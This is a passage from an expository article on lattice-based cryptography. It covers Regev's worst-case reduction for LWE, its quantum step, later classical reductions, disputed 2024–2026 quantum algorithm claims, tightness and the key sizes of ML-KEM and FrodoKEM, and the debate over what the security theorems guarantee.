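4. Go back to step 2 with the new samples.

Each round multiplies the width by √n/(αq), which is less than one half because αq is greater than 2√n. With the parameters of Regev's cryptosystem, the multiplier is about $\log^2 n/n$. For n = 500 and logarithms to base 2, this is 0.16, so each round narrows the samples by a factor of about six. Together, the 3n rounds narrow them by a factor of more than $8^n$, enough to offset the exponentially large starting width.

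Each round must also produce as many samples as it uses, because if the number halved each round, the reduction would have to start with exponentially many.

The rounds continue as long as r is at least √2 · qη, where η is the smoothing parameter. A round that starts exactly at this limit outputs samples of width

$$\sqrt2\,q\eta\cdot\frac{\sqrt n}{\alpha q} = \frac{\sqrt{2n}\,\eta}{\alpha}.$$

The samples have length at most about √n times this width, or √2 · nη/α. Since η exceeds $\lambda_n$ by at most a logarithmic factor, the samples solve SIVP within a factor of about n/α.

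For GapSVP, the reduction runs the same sampler on the dual lattice. The samples are the dual vectors that make up Aharonov and Regev's certificate that a point is far from a lattice. This certificate was easy to check, but nobody knew an efficient way to find one. The LWE solver provides a way.

### Making LWE samples from an arbitrary lattice

The decoder in step 2 receives a target x near the dual lattice. We write κ for the nearest dual vector and δ for the small difference x − κ. For every lattice vector v, the inner product ⟨κ, v⟩ is a whole number, so ⟨x, v⟩ is a whole number plus the small error ⟨δ, v⟩.

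Even without an LWE solver, we can use the samples to find κ when x is close enough to the dual lattice. As in Aharonov and Regev's certificate, the average of cos(2π⟨x, v⟩) over the samples v is high near the dual lattice and falls off farther away, so we can find κ by moving x in the direction that raises the average. This fails beyond a distance of about 1/r, where the average is too close to zero to measure with polynomially many samples.

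The LWE solver extends the range by a factor of αq. When v is written in a basis of the lattice and κ in the matching dual basis, ⟨κ, v⟩ is the inner product of their coefficient vectors. If a and s are the coefficient vectors of v and κ modulo q, then rounding ⟨x, v⟩ gives ⟨a, s⟩ plus a small error, modulo q. This is an LWE sample with secret s, and every lattice vector v gives another sample with the same secret.

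For example, take the lattice generated by (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The matching dual basis is (3/7, 1/7) and (−1/7, 2/7). Let q = 97 and let the target be x = (0.5744, 1.8591). Five lattice vectors from a Gaussian of width about 500 might give:

| Lattice vector v | Coefficients | a | ⟨x, v⟩ | Rounded, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (280, −77) | 109, −62 | (12, 35) | 17.68 | 18 |
| (−309, −81) | −144, 21 | (50, 21) | −328.08 | 60 |
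| (−268, 174) | −90, 88 | (7, 88) | 169.54 | 73 |
| (119, 91) | 64, 9 | (64, 9) | 237.53 | 44 |
| (−266, 7) | −113, 40 | (81, 40) | −139.78 | 54 |

The third and last columns are the five LWE samples from the earlier example, whose secret is (3, 5). So a solver that returns (3, 5) has found the dual vector nearest to x, 3 · (3/7, 1/7) + 5 · (−1/7, 2/7) = (4/7, 13/7), which is about 0.0036 away.

The solver expects vectors a that are uniformly random and errors that don't depend on them. Both conditions hold for every lattice:

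- The width r is more than q times the smoothing parameter, so all $q^n$ possible values of a are almost equally likely.
- Even when a is known, v can still be any lattice vector with those coefficients modulo q. The error ⟨δ, v⟩ is therefore still random, with a nearly Gaussian distribution of width r‖δ‖. This is at most αq whenever x is within the decoder's range.

If x is closer to the dual lattice than the range allows, the errors are narrower than those the solver is designed for. The difference is unknown, so the reduction runs the solver with various amounts of added noise and checks each answer.

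The solver gives the coefficients of κ only modulo q, but the true coefficients can be larger. To find the rest, the reduction subtracts the dual vector found so far from the target and divides the result by q. This gives a new target, q times closer to the dual lattice, whose secret is the next base-q digit of each coefficient. After n repetitions, the target is so close that rounding in an LLL-reduced basis finds the nearest dual vector.

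### Why the proof needs a quantum computer

Regev saw no way for an ordinary computer to use a decoder for the dual lattice to make shorter lattice vectors, even though the best known algorithms for this decoding take exponential time. The obvious way to produce a point close to the dual lattice is to choose a dual vector and add some noise, but the decoder then returns the dual vector we started with.

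On a quantum computer, recovering a value that we already have makes it possible to erase it. Quantum operations have to be reversible, so a program can't simply overwrite a stored number. It can clear the number only by computing it again from other data and subtracting. To make a sample of width r′, the quantum step works as follows:

1. Prepare a superposition of many dual vectors κ in one register, and a Gaussian superposition of noise vectors z of width 1/r′ in another.
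2. Add the first register to the second, which gives a superposition of pairs (κ, κ + z).
3. Use the decoder to compute κ from κ + z, and subtract it from the first register, leaving zero.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the second register and measure it.

The measurement gives a vector from the original lattice, with a Gaussian distribution of width r′. Without the third step, the first register would still hold the dual vector that was used. The second register would then behave like a single Gaussian bump centred on a random dual vector, and its Fourier transform would be Gaussian noise unrelated to the lattice. The third step erases the dual vector from the first register, so the Fourier transforms of the bumps around all the dual vectors interfere and cancel everywhere except at lattice points.

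The noise z can be as long as √n/r′, so the decoder must work up to that distance. Setting √n/r′ equal to the decoder's range of αq/r gives r′ = r√n/(αq). The cosine method, with a range of 1/r, would give samples of width r√n, which is wider than the original samples. The LWE solver must extend this range by a factor of more than √n to produce narrower samples, hence the condition on αq. The condition also roughly matches a limit on known attacks. Arora and Ge's algebraic method takes subexponential time when the errors are smaller than √n by a fixed power of n, but it loses this advantage at about √n.

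### What the modulus contributes

The decoder relies on reduction modulo q in several places, so the proof may fail for noisy linear equations over ordinary numbers. Multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) radio is a test case. Several antennas send a list x of whole numbers from 0 to M − 1, and the receiver gets y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes how the channel mixes the signals and e is noise.

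Dean and Goldsmith proposed using this for secrecy. The sender adjusts the signal for the channel to the intended receiver, who can decode it easily. An eavesdropper elsewhere receives it through an unrelated random matrix. Dean and Goldsmith adapted Regev's proof to argue that the eavesdropper's decoding problem is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. Several groups found counterexamples. Li (2026), in *Has MIMO decoding been proved hard from lattice problems?*, examined the argument step by step and concluded that the published proof doesn't establish the claim.

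One gap is that a MIMO solver needs rows of A with continuous Gaussian entries, but the reduction can supply only scaled lattice vectors. In the LWE proof, reducing modulo q makes the vectors uniform for any lattice. Dean and Goldsmith instead combine pairs of samples with weights that sum to 1, to fill the space between lattice points. This makes the noise too narrow, and two equal weights halve its variance. Li notes that weights whose squares sum to 1 would preserve the variance, but nothing shows that the resulting vectors are close to a continuous Gaussian.

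The errors also cause trouble in systems without a modulus. An LWE sample reveals v only modulo q, so ⟨δ, v⟩ remains random, whereas a sample without a modulus reveals v completely and so fixes ⟨δ, v⟩. According to Li, an LWE-style proof for such systems would need extra structure to replace both the cancellation modulo q and this remaining randomness. Some of the obvious repairs turn MIMO decoding into a modular problem.

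The modulus also matters for the difficulty of the equations themselves. Without it, the first two samples in the table, with the same errors, become

$$12s_1 + 35s_2 = 212, \qquad 50s_1 + 21s_2 = 254.$$

Their solution is about (2.96, 5.04), which rounds to the secret (3, 5), while elimination modulo 97 gave (22, 29). Over ordinary numbers, small errors on the right-hand side usually change the solution only slightly, and least squares averages them out over many equations. SIS, by contrast, stays hard without its modulus. Li's result concerns the proof but does not by itself give an attack, and MIMO systems may still offer secrecy for other reasons.

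### Classical reductions

In 2009, Chris Peikert found a reduction from GapSVP that uses no quantum computation. As Regev explains, Peikert's idea is that we can learn something about a lattice just from whether a decoder works.

We choose a random lattice point, add random noise of length at most d, and ask the decoder for the point. If the shortest nonzero vector is longer than 2d, only one lattice point lies within d of the result, and the decoder can return it. If the shortest vector is much shorter than d, two neighbouring points could have led to nearly the same result, so every decoder often chooses the wrong one. By testing decoders for several values of d, we can estimate $\lambda_1$. This is close to Goldreich and Goldwasser's interactive proof, with the LWE solver replacing the all-powerful prover.

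Without the quantum step, the samples never get narrower. The reduction has only the exponentially wide ones from LLL, so the decoder's range of αq/r is too small to be useful unless q is also exponentially large, about $2^{n/2}$. For n = 500, every number in the public key would need about 250 bits, instead of 18 or 19 with Regev's choice of q. A smaller modulus is enough if we assume the hardness of a non-standard version of GapSVP, in which the given basis already determines $\lambda_1$ to within a polynomial factor. The method does not extend to SIVP, because it only estimates a length.

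In 2013, Zvika Brakerski and four colleagues, including Peikert and Regev, brought the modulus back down to polynomial size. They first showed that LWE stays hard when the secret consists only of zeros and ones, provided the dimension grows by a factor of about $\log_2 q$. They then scaled all the samples down to a smaller modulus and rounded them. Rounding changes each entry of $\mathbf{a}$ by at most one half, and the change is multiplied by the matching entry of the secret. The extra error therefore stays small when the secret consists of zeros and ones, but it would overwhelm the rest of the sample if the secret's entries were as large as $q$.

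This greatly increases the dimension. With a modulus of $2^{k/2}$, the factor $\log_2 q$ is k/2, so a k-dimensional lattice problem becomes LWE in dimension about k²/2. The guarantee for LWE with n = 1,000 therefore comes from lattices of about 45 dimensions, where a computer can find a shortest vector exactly.

| Reduction | Worst-case problems | Type | LWE modulus | Lattice dimension for LWE in dimension n |
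|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regev, 2005 | GapSVP and SIVP | quantum | polynomial | n |
| Peikert, 2009 | GapSVP | classical | about $2^{n/2}$ | n |
| Brakerski and colleagues, 2013 | GapSVP | classical | polynomial | about √n |

The security of a lattice-based cipher meant to resist quantum attackers already depends on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers, so in practice it matters little that Regev's reduction is quantum. Classical reductions matter if large quantum computers could solve lattice problems but are not built for a long time, or ever.

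### The theorem read as an attack

Regev's theorem can also be used to attack lattice problems, because an efficient algorithm for LWE can be put into the loop to give a quantum algorithm for every lattice. In April 2024, Chen claimed in the preprint *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE when the errors are very small compared with the modulus. Combined with Regev's reduction, it would have solved GapSVP and SIVP on all n-dimensional lattices within a factor of about $n^{4.5}$. No quantum algorithm was known to do this in polynomial or even subexponential time for any polynomial factor.

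Since the factor in Regev's theorem is n/α, a factor of $n^{4.5}$ corresponds to α of about $n^{-3.5}$. Basic encryption uses α of about $n^{-0.5}$, so Chen's algorithm would not have broken it directly. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert recalled that the algorithm's range would have covered some of the more elaborate schemes. He didn't think the exact exponent mattered, because if the approach had been sound, others would probably have improved it.

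On April 18, eight days after the preprint's date, Chen reported that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in Step 9 of the algorithm. He didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

In September 2025, Zhang's *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* proposed a replacement for Steps 8 and 9. *Beyond LWE* reports that the current version of Zhang's paper states its consequences for LWE only under further assumptions, including that the algorithm is given side information about an offset that changes with every run. Daniel Apon published a rebuttal of two earlier versions. Even a correct repair would solve LWE only with many samples and very small errors, and would not break any scheme in use.

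Chen's claim shows how the worst-case theorem adds to our confidence in LWE. An attack that works only on random equations would be surprising, but nobody has spent decades trying to rule one out. Regev proved that any efficient attack in his theorem's parameter range would also solve problems on arbitrary lattices that researchers have studied for decades without success. This makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule one out.

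### The dihedral coset problem

Another quantum approach to lattice problems uses the dihedral coset problem. Its input is a supply of quantum registers, each in the state

$$|0, x\rangle + |1, x + s \bmod N\rangle,$$

with a fresh random number x every time and the same hidden number s. The task is to find s. Simply measuring a register gives either x or x + s, and both are uniformly random, so the result reveals nothing about s.

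The name comes from the dihedral group, the group of symmetries of a regular polygon. As Peikert explained on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the rotations alone form a cyclic group, and finding a hidden shift in a cyclic group is the core task in Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms. The dihedral group also includes flips, and adding them seems to be enough to make known quantum methods fail.

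In 2002, Regev reduced unique-SVP to this problem. The reduction prepares a superposition of many lattice points, divides space into large cells, and measures only which cell the point is in. Usually two points remain, and they differ by the unusually short vector u. The reduction marks one of them 0 and the other 1, and packs the n coordinates of each into a single number, so that u becomes the hidden shift s. Sometimes a cell wall separates the two points, leaving a faulty register with only one of them. If the solver uses a polynomial number of registers, the reduction can make faults so rare that most runs contain none, but this requires a larger approximation factor.

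In 2018, Brakerski, Elena Kirshanova, Damien Stehlé and Weiqiang Wen showed that LWE is equivalent, for certain parameters, to an extrapolated version of the dihedral coset problem, in which the registers hold longer sequences such as x, x + s, x + 2s.

The known quantum algorithms don't yet exploit these links. Greg Kuperberg's algorithm for the dihedral problem takes $2^{O(\sqrt{\log N})}$ steps. In Regev's reduction, N has about 4n² binary digits, so this becomes $2^{O(n)}$, no better than classical lattice algorithms. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) gives a much faster method for moduli that are powers of two. But it needs quasi-polynomially many registers, roughly $n^{\log n}$, and the reduction from LWE supplies only polynomially many.

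In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed an efficient algorithm for the original problem in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. The algorithm would also have given efficient quantum algorithms for approximate SVP and LWE. Cryptographers took the claim seriously because Simon's 1994 work had inspired Shor's algorithm.

The argument failed within days. According to *Beyond LWE*, Apon identified a false lemma, and someone posted a one-page counterexample to it. On August 15, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that the algorithm keeps too little information after its third step to recover the hidden shift. They used Lean to check their main bound for a formal model of the algorithm.

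Simon has not withdrawn the claim. In October, he argued that the refutation ignores a selection step, in which the algorithm keeps only groups of registers that give a particular measurement result. *Beyond LWE* answers that selection can increase the algorithm's advantage by a factor of at most about one over the probability of being selected. If that probability isn't negligible, an exponentially small advantage stays negligible.

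As far as anyone knows, the dihedral coset problem is as hard as it was before the events of 2026, but those events led researchers to work out what an efficient solution would imply. Such a solution would make it possible to solve SIVP and SIS as well as LWE. It would give an algorithm for unique-SVP, and from that a decoder for points near a lattice. Regev's quantum step could then use the decoder to find short lattice vectors.

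### Three papers on unstructured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published three papers that strengthen the theory of unstructured lattices. A fourth paper contains a quantum algorithm for module lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm doesn't break any deployed standard. An internal research version of Claude found the results, and AI models wrote Lean proofs of all the main theorems. The Chinese technology account 每日天使 (2026) reports in *人类最强加密防线被破解？* that the three papers on unstructured lattices contain 51 main theorems and total 258 pages.

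The first of them, *Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP*, shows that an efficient LWE solver would also give a quantum algorithm for finding a nearly shortest vector. Regev's theorem covers estimating the length of the shortest vector and finding n short independent vectors (SIVP), but neither directly gives a nearly shortest vector. Knowing the shortest vector's length doesn't locate it, and a solution to SIVP can consist of vectors as long as $\gamma\lambda_n$, which may be far greater than $\lambda_1$.

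The second, *A converse of the dual attack*, shows that SIVP and LWE are equivalent for quantum computers when the noise is small, so an efficient quantum algorithm for either problem would give one for the other. A dual attack uses short vectors to recognize LWE samples, much as a SIS solver does. This reduces LWE to finding short vectors, the opposite direction from Regev's theorem.

The third, *Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically*, improves most clearly on Regev's result for encryption. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. Regev's cryptosystem needs GapSVP or SIVP to be hard for quantum computers at a factor of about $n^{1.5}$. The new construction needs only GapSVP to be hard, at a factor of about $n$, and its security proof is classical. The smaller factor makes the assumption safer and matches the one Micciancio and Regev reached for hash functions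 in 2004.

CIRG, the group of cryptographers who reviewed the results, agrees that these findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography on unstructured lattices.

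## What the theorems guarantee at the key sizes in use

The guarantees of Ajtai, Regev and their successors are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the dimension n grows without limit. But a real key has a fixed size, and "polynomial time" puts no limit on how long an algorithm takes at that size. For example, an algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps runs in polynomial time, but in dimension 1,024 it would need $2^{500}$ steps. To learn anything about a particular key from the theorems, we need to know how long the reduction takes and how hard the worst-case problem is in that key's dimension.

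### Tightness

Suppose an attacker breaks a scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction turns the attack into an algorithm that solves the worst-case problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The ratio T′ε/(Tε′) is called the tightness gap, and a reduction is tight if the gap is close to 1. If the gap is $2^{40}$ and the worst-case problem takes $2^{128}$ steps, the reduction guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least $2^{88}$ steps. If the gap is large enough, the reduction gives no assurance that the scheme is secure, because it would turn a break into an algorithm slower than those we already have for the worst-case problem.

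Regev's reduction has a huge gap because its loops are nested. Each of its roughly 3n rounds produces many samples, and each sample takes many calls to the LWE solver. If the attacker can only distinguish LWE samples from random ones, each call takes many more runs of the attacker's program.

Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, multiplied these numbers out for the parameters of Regev's cryptosystem. Suppose the attacker uses $n^c$ samples and succeeds for a fraction $n^{-d_1}$ of secrets with advantage $n^{-d_2}$. The reduction then makes about

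$$n^{11 + c + d_1 + 2d_2}$$

calls. They took n = 1,024 and c = 1. A scheme with 128-bit security also has to resist very fast attacks that succeed with probability only $2^{-128}$, which is $n^{-12.8}$, so they set $d_1$ and $d_2$ to 12.8. The exponent is then 50.4, which means $2^{504}$ calls. They put the fastest quantum algorithm for exact SVP in this dimension at about $2^{293}$ steps, and the best exponent known today gives $2^{262}$. Even an attack that took a single step would therefore lead to a uselessly slow lattice algorithm.

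Similar problems affect related theorems. Koblitz, Samajder and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Analysis of Approximate Ideal-SIVP to Decision Ring-LWE Reduction*, found that the gap for a structured version of LWE is large enough to "vitiate any meaningful security guarantee". Bakos Lang, in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for the SIS Problem*, found that most of the reductions don't apply to the parameters of two SIS-based signature schemes.

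Some of the loss is easy to repair, since Regev wrote the proof for clarity, not speed. *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security* (Sarkar and Singha, 2019) studies the test that checks whether a proposed secret is correct. The original version of the test is reliable only in dimensions of around 400,000, but a different rejection threshold fixes this.

### The dimension at which the theorem starts to apply

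A faster reduction would not be enough, because the approximation factor is also too large. With Regev's parameters, n/α is about 3 million when n = 1,024. By the standard estimates for lattice reduction, an ordinary computer can solve SIVP to within that factor on random lattices of this dimension. Even a perfectly tight reduction would therefore show only that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as a problem that is already easy, except perhaps on unusual lattices. At this dimension, current algorithms could also solve SIVP to within a factor of n, which is roughly what Anthropic's new encryption scheme achieves.

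*Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions* (Gärtner, 2023) works out how large n must be for the theorem to guarantee 128-bit security against eavesdroppers. The paper speeds up Regev's reduction and applies it to an encryption scheme much like FrodoKEM, which is based on plain LWE. It assumes that no quantum algorithm will solve approximate SIVP faster than today's best heuristic methods.

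| Basis for the estimate | Smallest dimension |
|---|---|
| Best heuristic algorithms, fixed error width | 39,419 |
| Best heuristic algorithms, variable error width | 32,890 |
| Best heuristic algorithms, ignoring the reduction's running time | about 9,400 |
| Only algorithms with a full proof, fixed error width | 5,782 |
| Only algorithms with a full proof, variable error width | 4,701 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures for the first two rows, 35,800 and 29,900. Typical LWE schemes use a dimension of about 1,000.

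In the first row, the modulus q has 34 bits. Breaking the scheme would give an SIVP algorithm that takes about $2^{614}$ steps and achieves an approximation factor of about $2^{50}$, which is just better than the best known methods. Written out in full, the matrix of random vectors in the public key would take up 6.6 gigabytes, compared with 768 kilobytes for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Letting the error width vary within a small range allows a smaller dimension, because the reduction no longer has to search for the right amount of noise to add.

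The third row supports Gärtner's conclusion that the approximation factor is arguably a bigger obstacle than the running time. In the last two rows, only algorithms proved to work on every lattice count, because some lattices may defeat the heuristic ones. Below the dimensions in those rows, breaking the scheme wouldn't yield a worst-case algorithm better than even the proved ones. The estimate assumes that solving SVP exactly takes $2^{n/2}$ steps, so the faster proved algorithms of 2026 raise the minimum dimension.

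Gärtner doesn't consider the last two rows a reasonable basis for choosing parameters, because nobody knows of any lattices on which approximate SIVP is much harder than on random ones. The main estimate therefore uses the difficulty of random lattices in place of the worst case. All the evidence for quantifying that difficulty comes from typical lattices.

Much lower figures had circulated before. In 2017 Chris Peikert, one of FrodoKEM's designers, suggested to a committee of the US National Academies that a few thousand dimensions would be enough. In 2021 he pointed to a master's thesis by Gates (2018), which gave 1,460 and 1,870, though he had not checked the analysis. Gärtner found that Gates had assumed approximate SIVP to be as hard as an exact lattice problem, which greatly overestimates its difficulty at such large approximation factors. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on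 the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein calls this "an embarrassing mistake". ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024, and Bernstein notes that no complete proof comes close to covering even dimension 10,000.

### Errors too small for the theorem

Regev's theorem also requires an error width of more than 2√n, and the width is √(2π) times the standard deviation. In dimension 512, the standard deviation must therefore exceed

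$$\frac{2\sqrt{512}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 18.$$

Deployed schemes use far smaller errors:

| Scheme | Dimension | Standard deviation of errors in the public key | Minimum in Regev's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 512 | 1.22 | 18.1 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 25.5 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | 640 | 2.8 | 20.2 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 976 | 2.3 | 24.9 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 1,344 | 1.4 | 29.3 |

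ML-KEM's errors aren't Gaussian either. In the smallest version, each error in the public key is the number of heads in three coin flips minus the number in three more, so it lies between −3 and 3. The larger versions use two sets of two flips instead. Smart points out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that Regev's condition fails for both Kyber, which became ML-KEM, and the signature scheme Dilithium. Smart gives Kyber's standard deviation as 2, which is too high, but the condition fails by a wide margin at the correct value too.

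The designers can't increase the errors without also changing other parameters. When ML-KEM-512 decrypts a message, the leftover noise is a sum of about 1,024 products of two small random numbers. With the actual errors, the noise has a standard deviation of about 44, ignoring the noise from compressing the ciphertext. To decrypt correctly, the noise must stay below q/4, which is about 832. If every small number had a standard deviation of 18, the noise would have a standard deviation of over 10,000, and the receiver would get random bits. A larger modulus q would allow more noise, but LWE gets easier when q grows and the errors stay the same, so n would have to grow too.

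A scheme can fall outside the theorem's conditions and still be secure. Arora and Ge's attack on small errors needs many samples, but a public key typically contains only about n. An attacker can make more by adding up small multiples of the existing ones, but this also enlarges the errors.

FrodoKEM's designers wanted a theorem that covers small errors. In their 2018 presentation *FrodoKEM*, Alkim, Bos and colleagues said they chose the parameters partly "to conform to a worst-case/average-case reduction". They meant a weaker theorem than Regev's. Its worst-case problem is bounded distance decoding with discrete Gaussian samples (BDDwDGS), in which the solver must decode a point near an arbitrary lattice, given Gaussian samples from the dual lattice.

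This is the decoding step of Regev's loop on its own. Since the samples come with the problem, the reduction needs no quantum step to produce narrower ones, and the errors don't have to exceed 2√n. But the worst-case assumption is stronger, because the problem has to stay hard even with samples that nobody knows how to produce efficiently for an arbitrary lattice. Peikert calls the problem well studied, but Quan Thoi Minh Nguyen, a participant in the NIST forum for post-quantum cryptography, called it "far less cryptanalyzed" than SIVP.

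The weaker theorem is also far from tight. FrodoKEM's specification says its theorems rule out attacks on the relevant LWE parameters unless they also break worst-case lattice problems. The *OFFICIAL COMMENT* on FrodoKEM in the same forum disputes this because the specification itself calls the reduction "non-tight". Gärtner doesn't expect this approach to support parameters much smaller than those in the table of dimensions.

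### How designers choose parameters

Designers estimate how much computation the best known attacks need and increase the parameters until that amount is high enough. There are two main attacks on LWE. The primal attack builds a lattice from the samples in which the secret and the errors form an unusually short vector, then searches for that vector. The dual attack uses short vectors to recognize LWE samples, as a SIS solver does.

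Both attacks rely on an algorithm called BKZ, which generalizes LLL. BKZ takes a block of β consecutive basis vectors, removes their components along the earlier basis vectors, and finds a shortest vector in the lattice generated by what remains. It inserts that vector at the front of the block, moves one position along, and passes over the whole basis this way several times. Larger blocks produce shorter vectors, but each block requires solving exact SVP in dimension β, which takes about $2^{0.292\beta}$ steps on an ordinary computer. So a designer works out the smallest β that would expose the secret and how many steps the attack would then take. Smart describes the usual tool for this, the lattice-estimator, which tries all the known lattice attacks. Cryptographers generally accept parameters if the fastest attack takes more than $2^{128}$ operations.

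Kyber's designers followed this method, treating its structured problem as plain LWE because the best known attacks did not use the structure. Their calculation depends on nobody finding a much better attack on LWE with Kyber's errors and dimensions, and it does not use Regev's theorem.

The estimates shift as attacks improve. Bernstein's *Algorithms for attacking lattices* traces the exponent for exact SVP from 0.415 in 2008 to 0.292 in 2015, which cut the estimated work for a block size of 400 from $2^{166}$ to $2^{117}$. A 2010 proposal for an LWE scheme gave an estimate of about $2^{150}$ operations to break dimension 256. Later attacks lowered that figure so far that FrodoKEM moved to much larger dimensions. The cr.yp.to blog lists further speedups from October and December 2025, each claimed to remove a few bits of security, and a February 2026 paper that claims to remove a few more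 by using ML-KEM's module structure.

### The dispute over what the theorems are worth

In 2008, Daniele Micciancio and Regev already considered parameters based on the worst-case theorem too conservative. They valued the theorem as assurance that "there are no fundamental flaws in the design of our cryptographic construction". They argued that attacks would probably work only for small parameters.

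Peikert defended this view on the NIST forum in June 2021. Cryptographers have to choose a distribution of random lattices from a vast range of possibilities, and many of their choices turned out to have weaknesses that let attackers avoid solving the general lattice problem. Peikert concluded that people are "just not very good at designing or identifying hard average-case lattice problems". The theorems helped cryptographers settle on SIS and LWE and focus their research on those two problems. Both have withstood that research, even at parameters the theorems don't cover.

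Peikert was replying to Bernstein's *Looseness, security risks, and LWR vs. LWE* (2021). Bernstein had asked NIST to give the theorems "negative weight" and mark down submissions that advertised them. He argued that designers who choose a system because it has a loose proof may end up with a weaker system, and that working on such proofs takes time away from studying attacks. An attack had already exploited the looseness of the security proof for MQDSS, a signature scheme in NIST's competition. Bernstein later broke a security claim for the original FrodoKEM-640 by exploiting a gap in a different proof. An attacker who collects $2^{40}$ ciphertexts sent to one key can decrypt one of them with a large attack that is feasible today. The designers have since revised the scheme.

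Peikert answered that a reduction can be loose in two ways, in success probability or in running time. In every known case where looseness led to an attack, including MQDSS, the reduction lost success probability. Regev's reduction loses almost none and is loose only in running time, and Peikert knew of no real scheme harmed by this second kind of looseness.

Bernstein responded with a counterexample based on discrete logarithms. Suppose a designer restricts the secret exponents to the lowest millionth of their range. A solver for these short exponents can find an arbitrary logarithm if we first multiply by random powers of the generator until the exponent lands in the short range. This takes about a million tries but loses almost no success probability. Yet the short exponents are weaker, because the best known generic attack takes time proportional to the square root of the range and so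 runs a thousand times faster. Peikert called the example contrived, since nobody would propose such a system without noticing the attack. Mike Hamburg, also a cryptographer on the forum, observed that whenever a reduction can be repeated and its answers checked, lost probability can be traded for extra running time, which makes it hard to treat looseness in one as dangerous and looseness in the other as harmless.

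The theorems also don't show that the worst-case problem is hard. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of discrete logarithms in fields with $2^k$ elements. For each k, a tight random self-reduction makes random instances as hard as the worst ones, but researchers have since found fast algorithms for all instances.

The same paper describes what may be the theorem's best practical success. Regev's proof included the condition on the error width six years before Arora and Ge's attack showed that the problem is easier when the condition isn't met. Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether the tightness gap might likewise point to undiscovered attacks.

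Hamburg took a middle position, calling it "perfectly acceptable" to use the theorems to justify design decisions but adding that "they just aren't meaningful as security arguments for the whole system". The record supports this view. Regev's theorem is good evidence that LWE with wide Gaussian errors has no hidden structural flaw that appears in every dimension. ML-KEM's errors are narrower and have a different distribution, so even this limited assurance applies to it only by analogy. Confidence in its key sizes comes from the failure of attacks.

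## Structured lattices and the results of 2026

Regev's theorem doesn't cover ML-KEM, both because ML-KEM's errors are too small and because the theorem assumes independent random equations, while ML-KEM gets its equations by multiplying polynomials. This makes keys small and encryption fast, but it gives the underlying lattices symmetries that ordinary lattices lack. Similar theorems exist for these structured problems, but their worst case covers only structured lattices.

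### Smaller keys from polynomial multiplication

Take polynomials with whole-number coefficients and replace $x^4$ by −1 wherever it appears. The result is the ring $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^4+1)$, whose elements have four coefficients each. Multiplying by x moves every coefficient up one place and brings the last one back to the front with its sign changed. For $a = 5 + 2x + 7x^2 + 3x^3$,

$$ax = -3 + 5x + 2x^2 + 7x^3, \qquad ax^3 = -2 - 7x - 3x^2 + 5x^3.$$

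To multiply a by $s = 1 + x - x^3$, we add a and ax and subtract ax³, which gives $4 + 14x + 12x^2 + 5x^3$. The same calculation in matrix form is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 & -7 & -2\\ 2 & 5 & -3 & -7\\ 7 & 2 & 5 & -3\\ 3 & 7 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\14\\12\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A Ring-LWE sample is a pair (a, as + e) modulo q, where a is a random polynomial, s is the secret polynomial, and e has small coefficients. With q = 97, $e = 1 - x^2$, and one choice of a and s, the second entry is $5 + 14x + 11x^2 + 5x^3$. This sample gives four LWE equations in the four coefficients of s, and the four random coefficients of a determine all sixteen entries of the matrix.

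Module-LWE lies between the plain and ring versions. Its secret is a list of k polynomials with n coefficients each, and its matrix is a k × k table of polynomials. The number k is the rank, n is the degree of the ring, and the total dimension is N = nk. Setting k = 1 gives Ring-LWE, and setting n = 1 gives plain LWE. ML-KEM uses n = 256 with k = 2, 3 or 4.

| Problem | Random numbers in the matrix when N = 512 | Public key of an actual scheme |
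|---|---|---|
| Plain LWE | 262,144 | 9,616 bytes (FrodoKEM-640) |
| Module-LWE, rank 2 | 1,024 | 800 bytes (ML-KEM-512) |
| Ring-LWE | 512 | 928 bytes (NewHope-512) |

All three schemes make their keys smaller by sending a short seed instead of the matrix, which both sides then generate from the seed. With FrodoKEM, both sides must still generate about 410,000 numbers and multiply by them. NewHope, an earlier candidate in NIST's competition, has a slightly larger key than ML-KEM-512 because it uses a larger modulus.

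Fast multiplication relies on the roots of $x^n + 1$ modulo q. Modulo 97, the polynomial $x^4 + 1$ has the roots 33, 47, 50 and 64. The values of a polynomial at these four points determine it, and we can multiply the values at each point separately. At 33, a equals 75 and s equals 84, so their product modulo 97 is 92. The polynomial $4 + 14x + 12x^2 + 5x^3$ has the same value there. A version of the fast Fourier transform converts between coefficients and values in about n log n steps, while multiplying by a general matrix takes n² steps.

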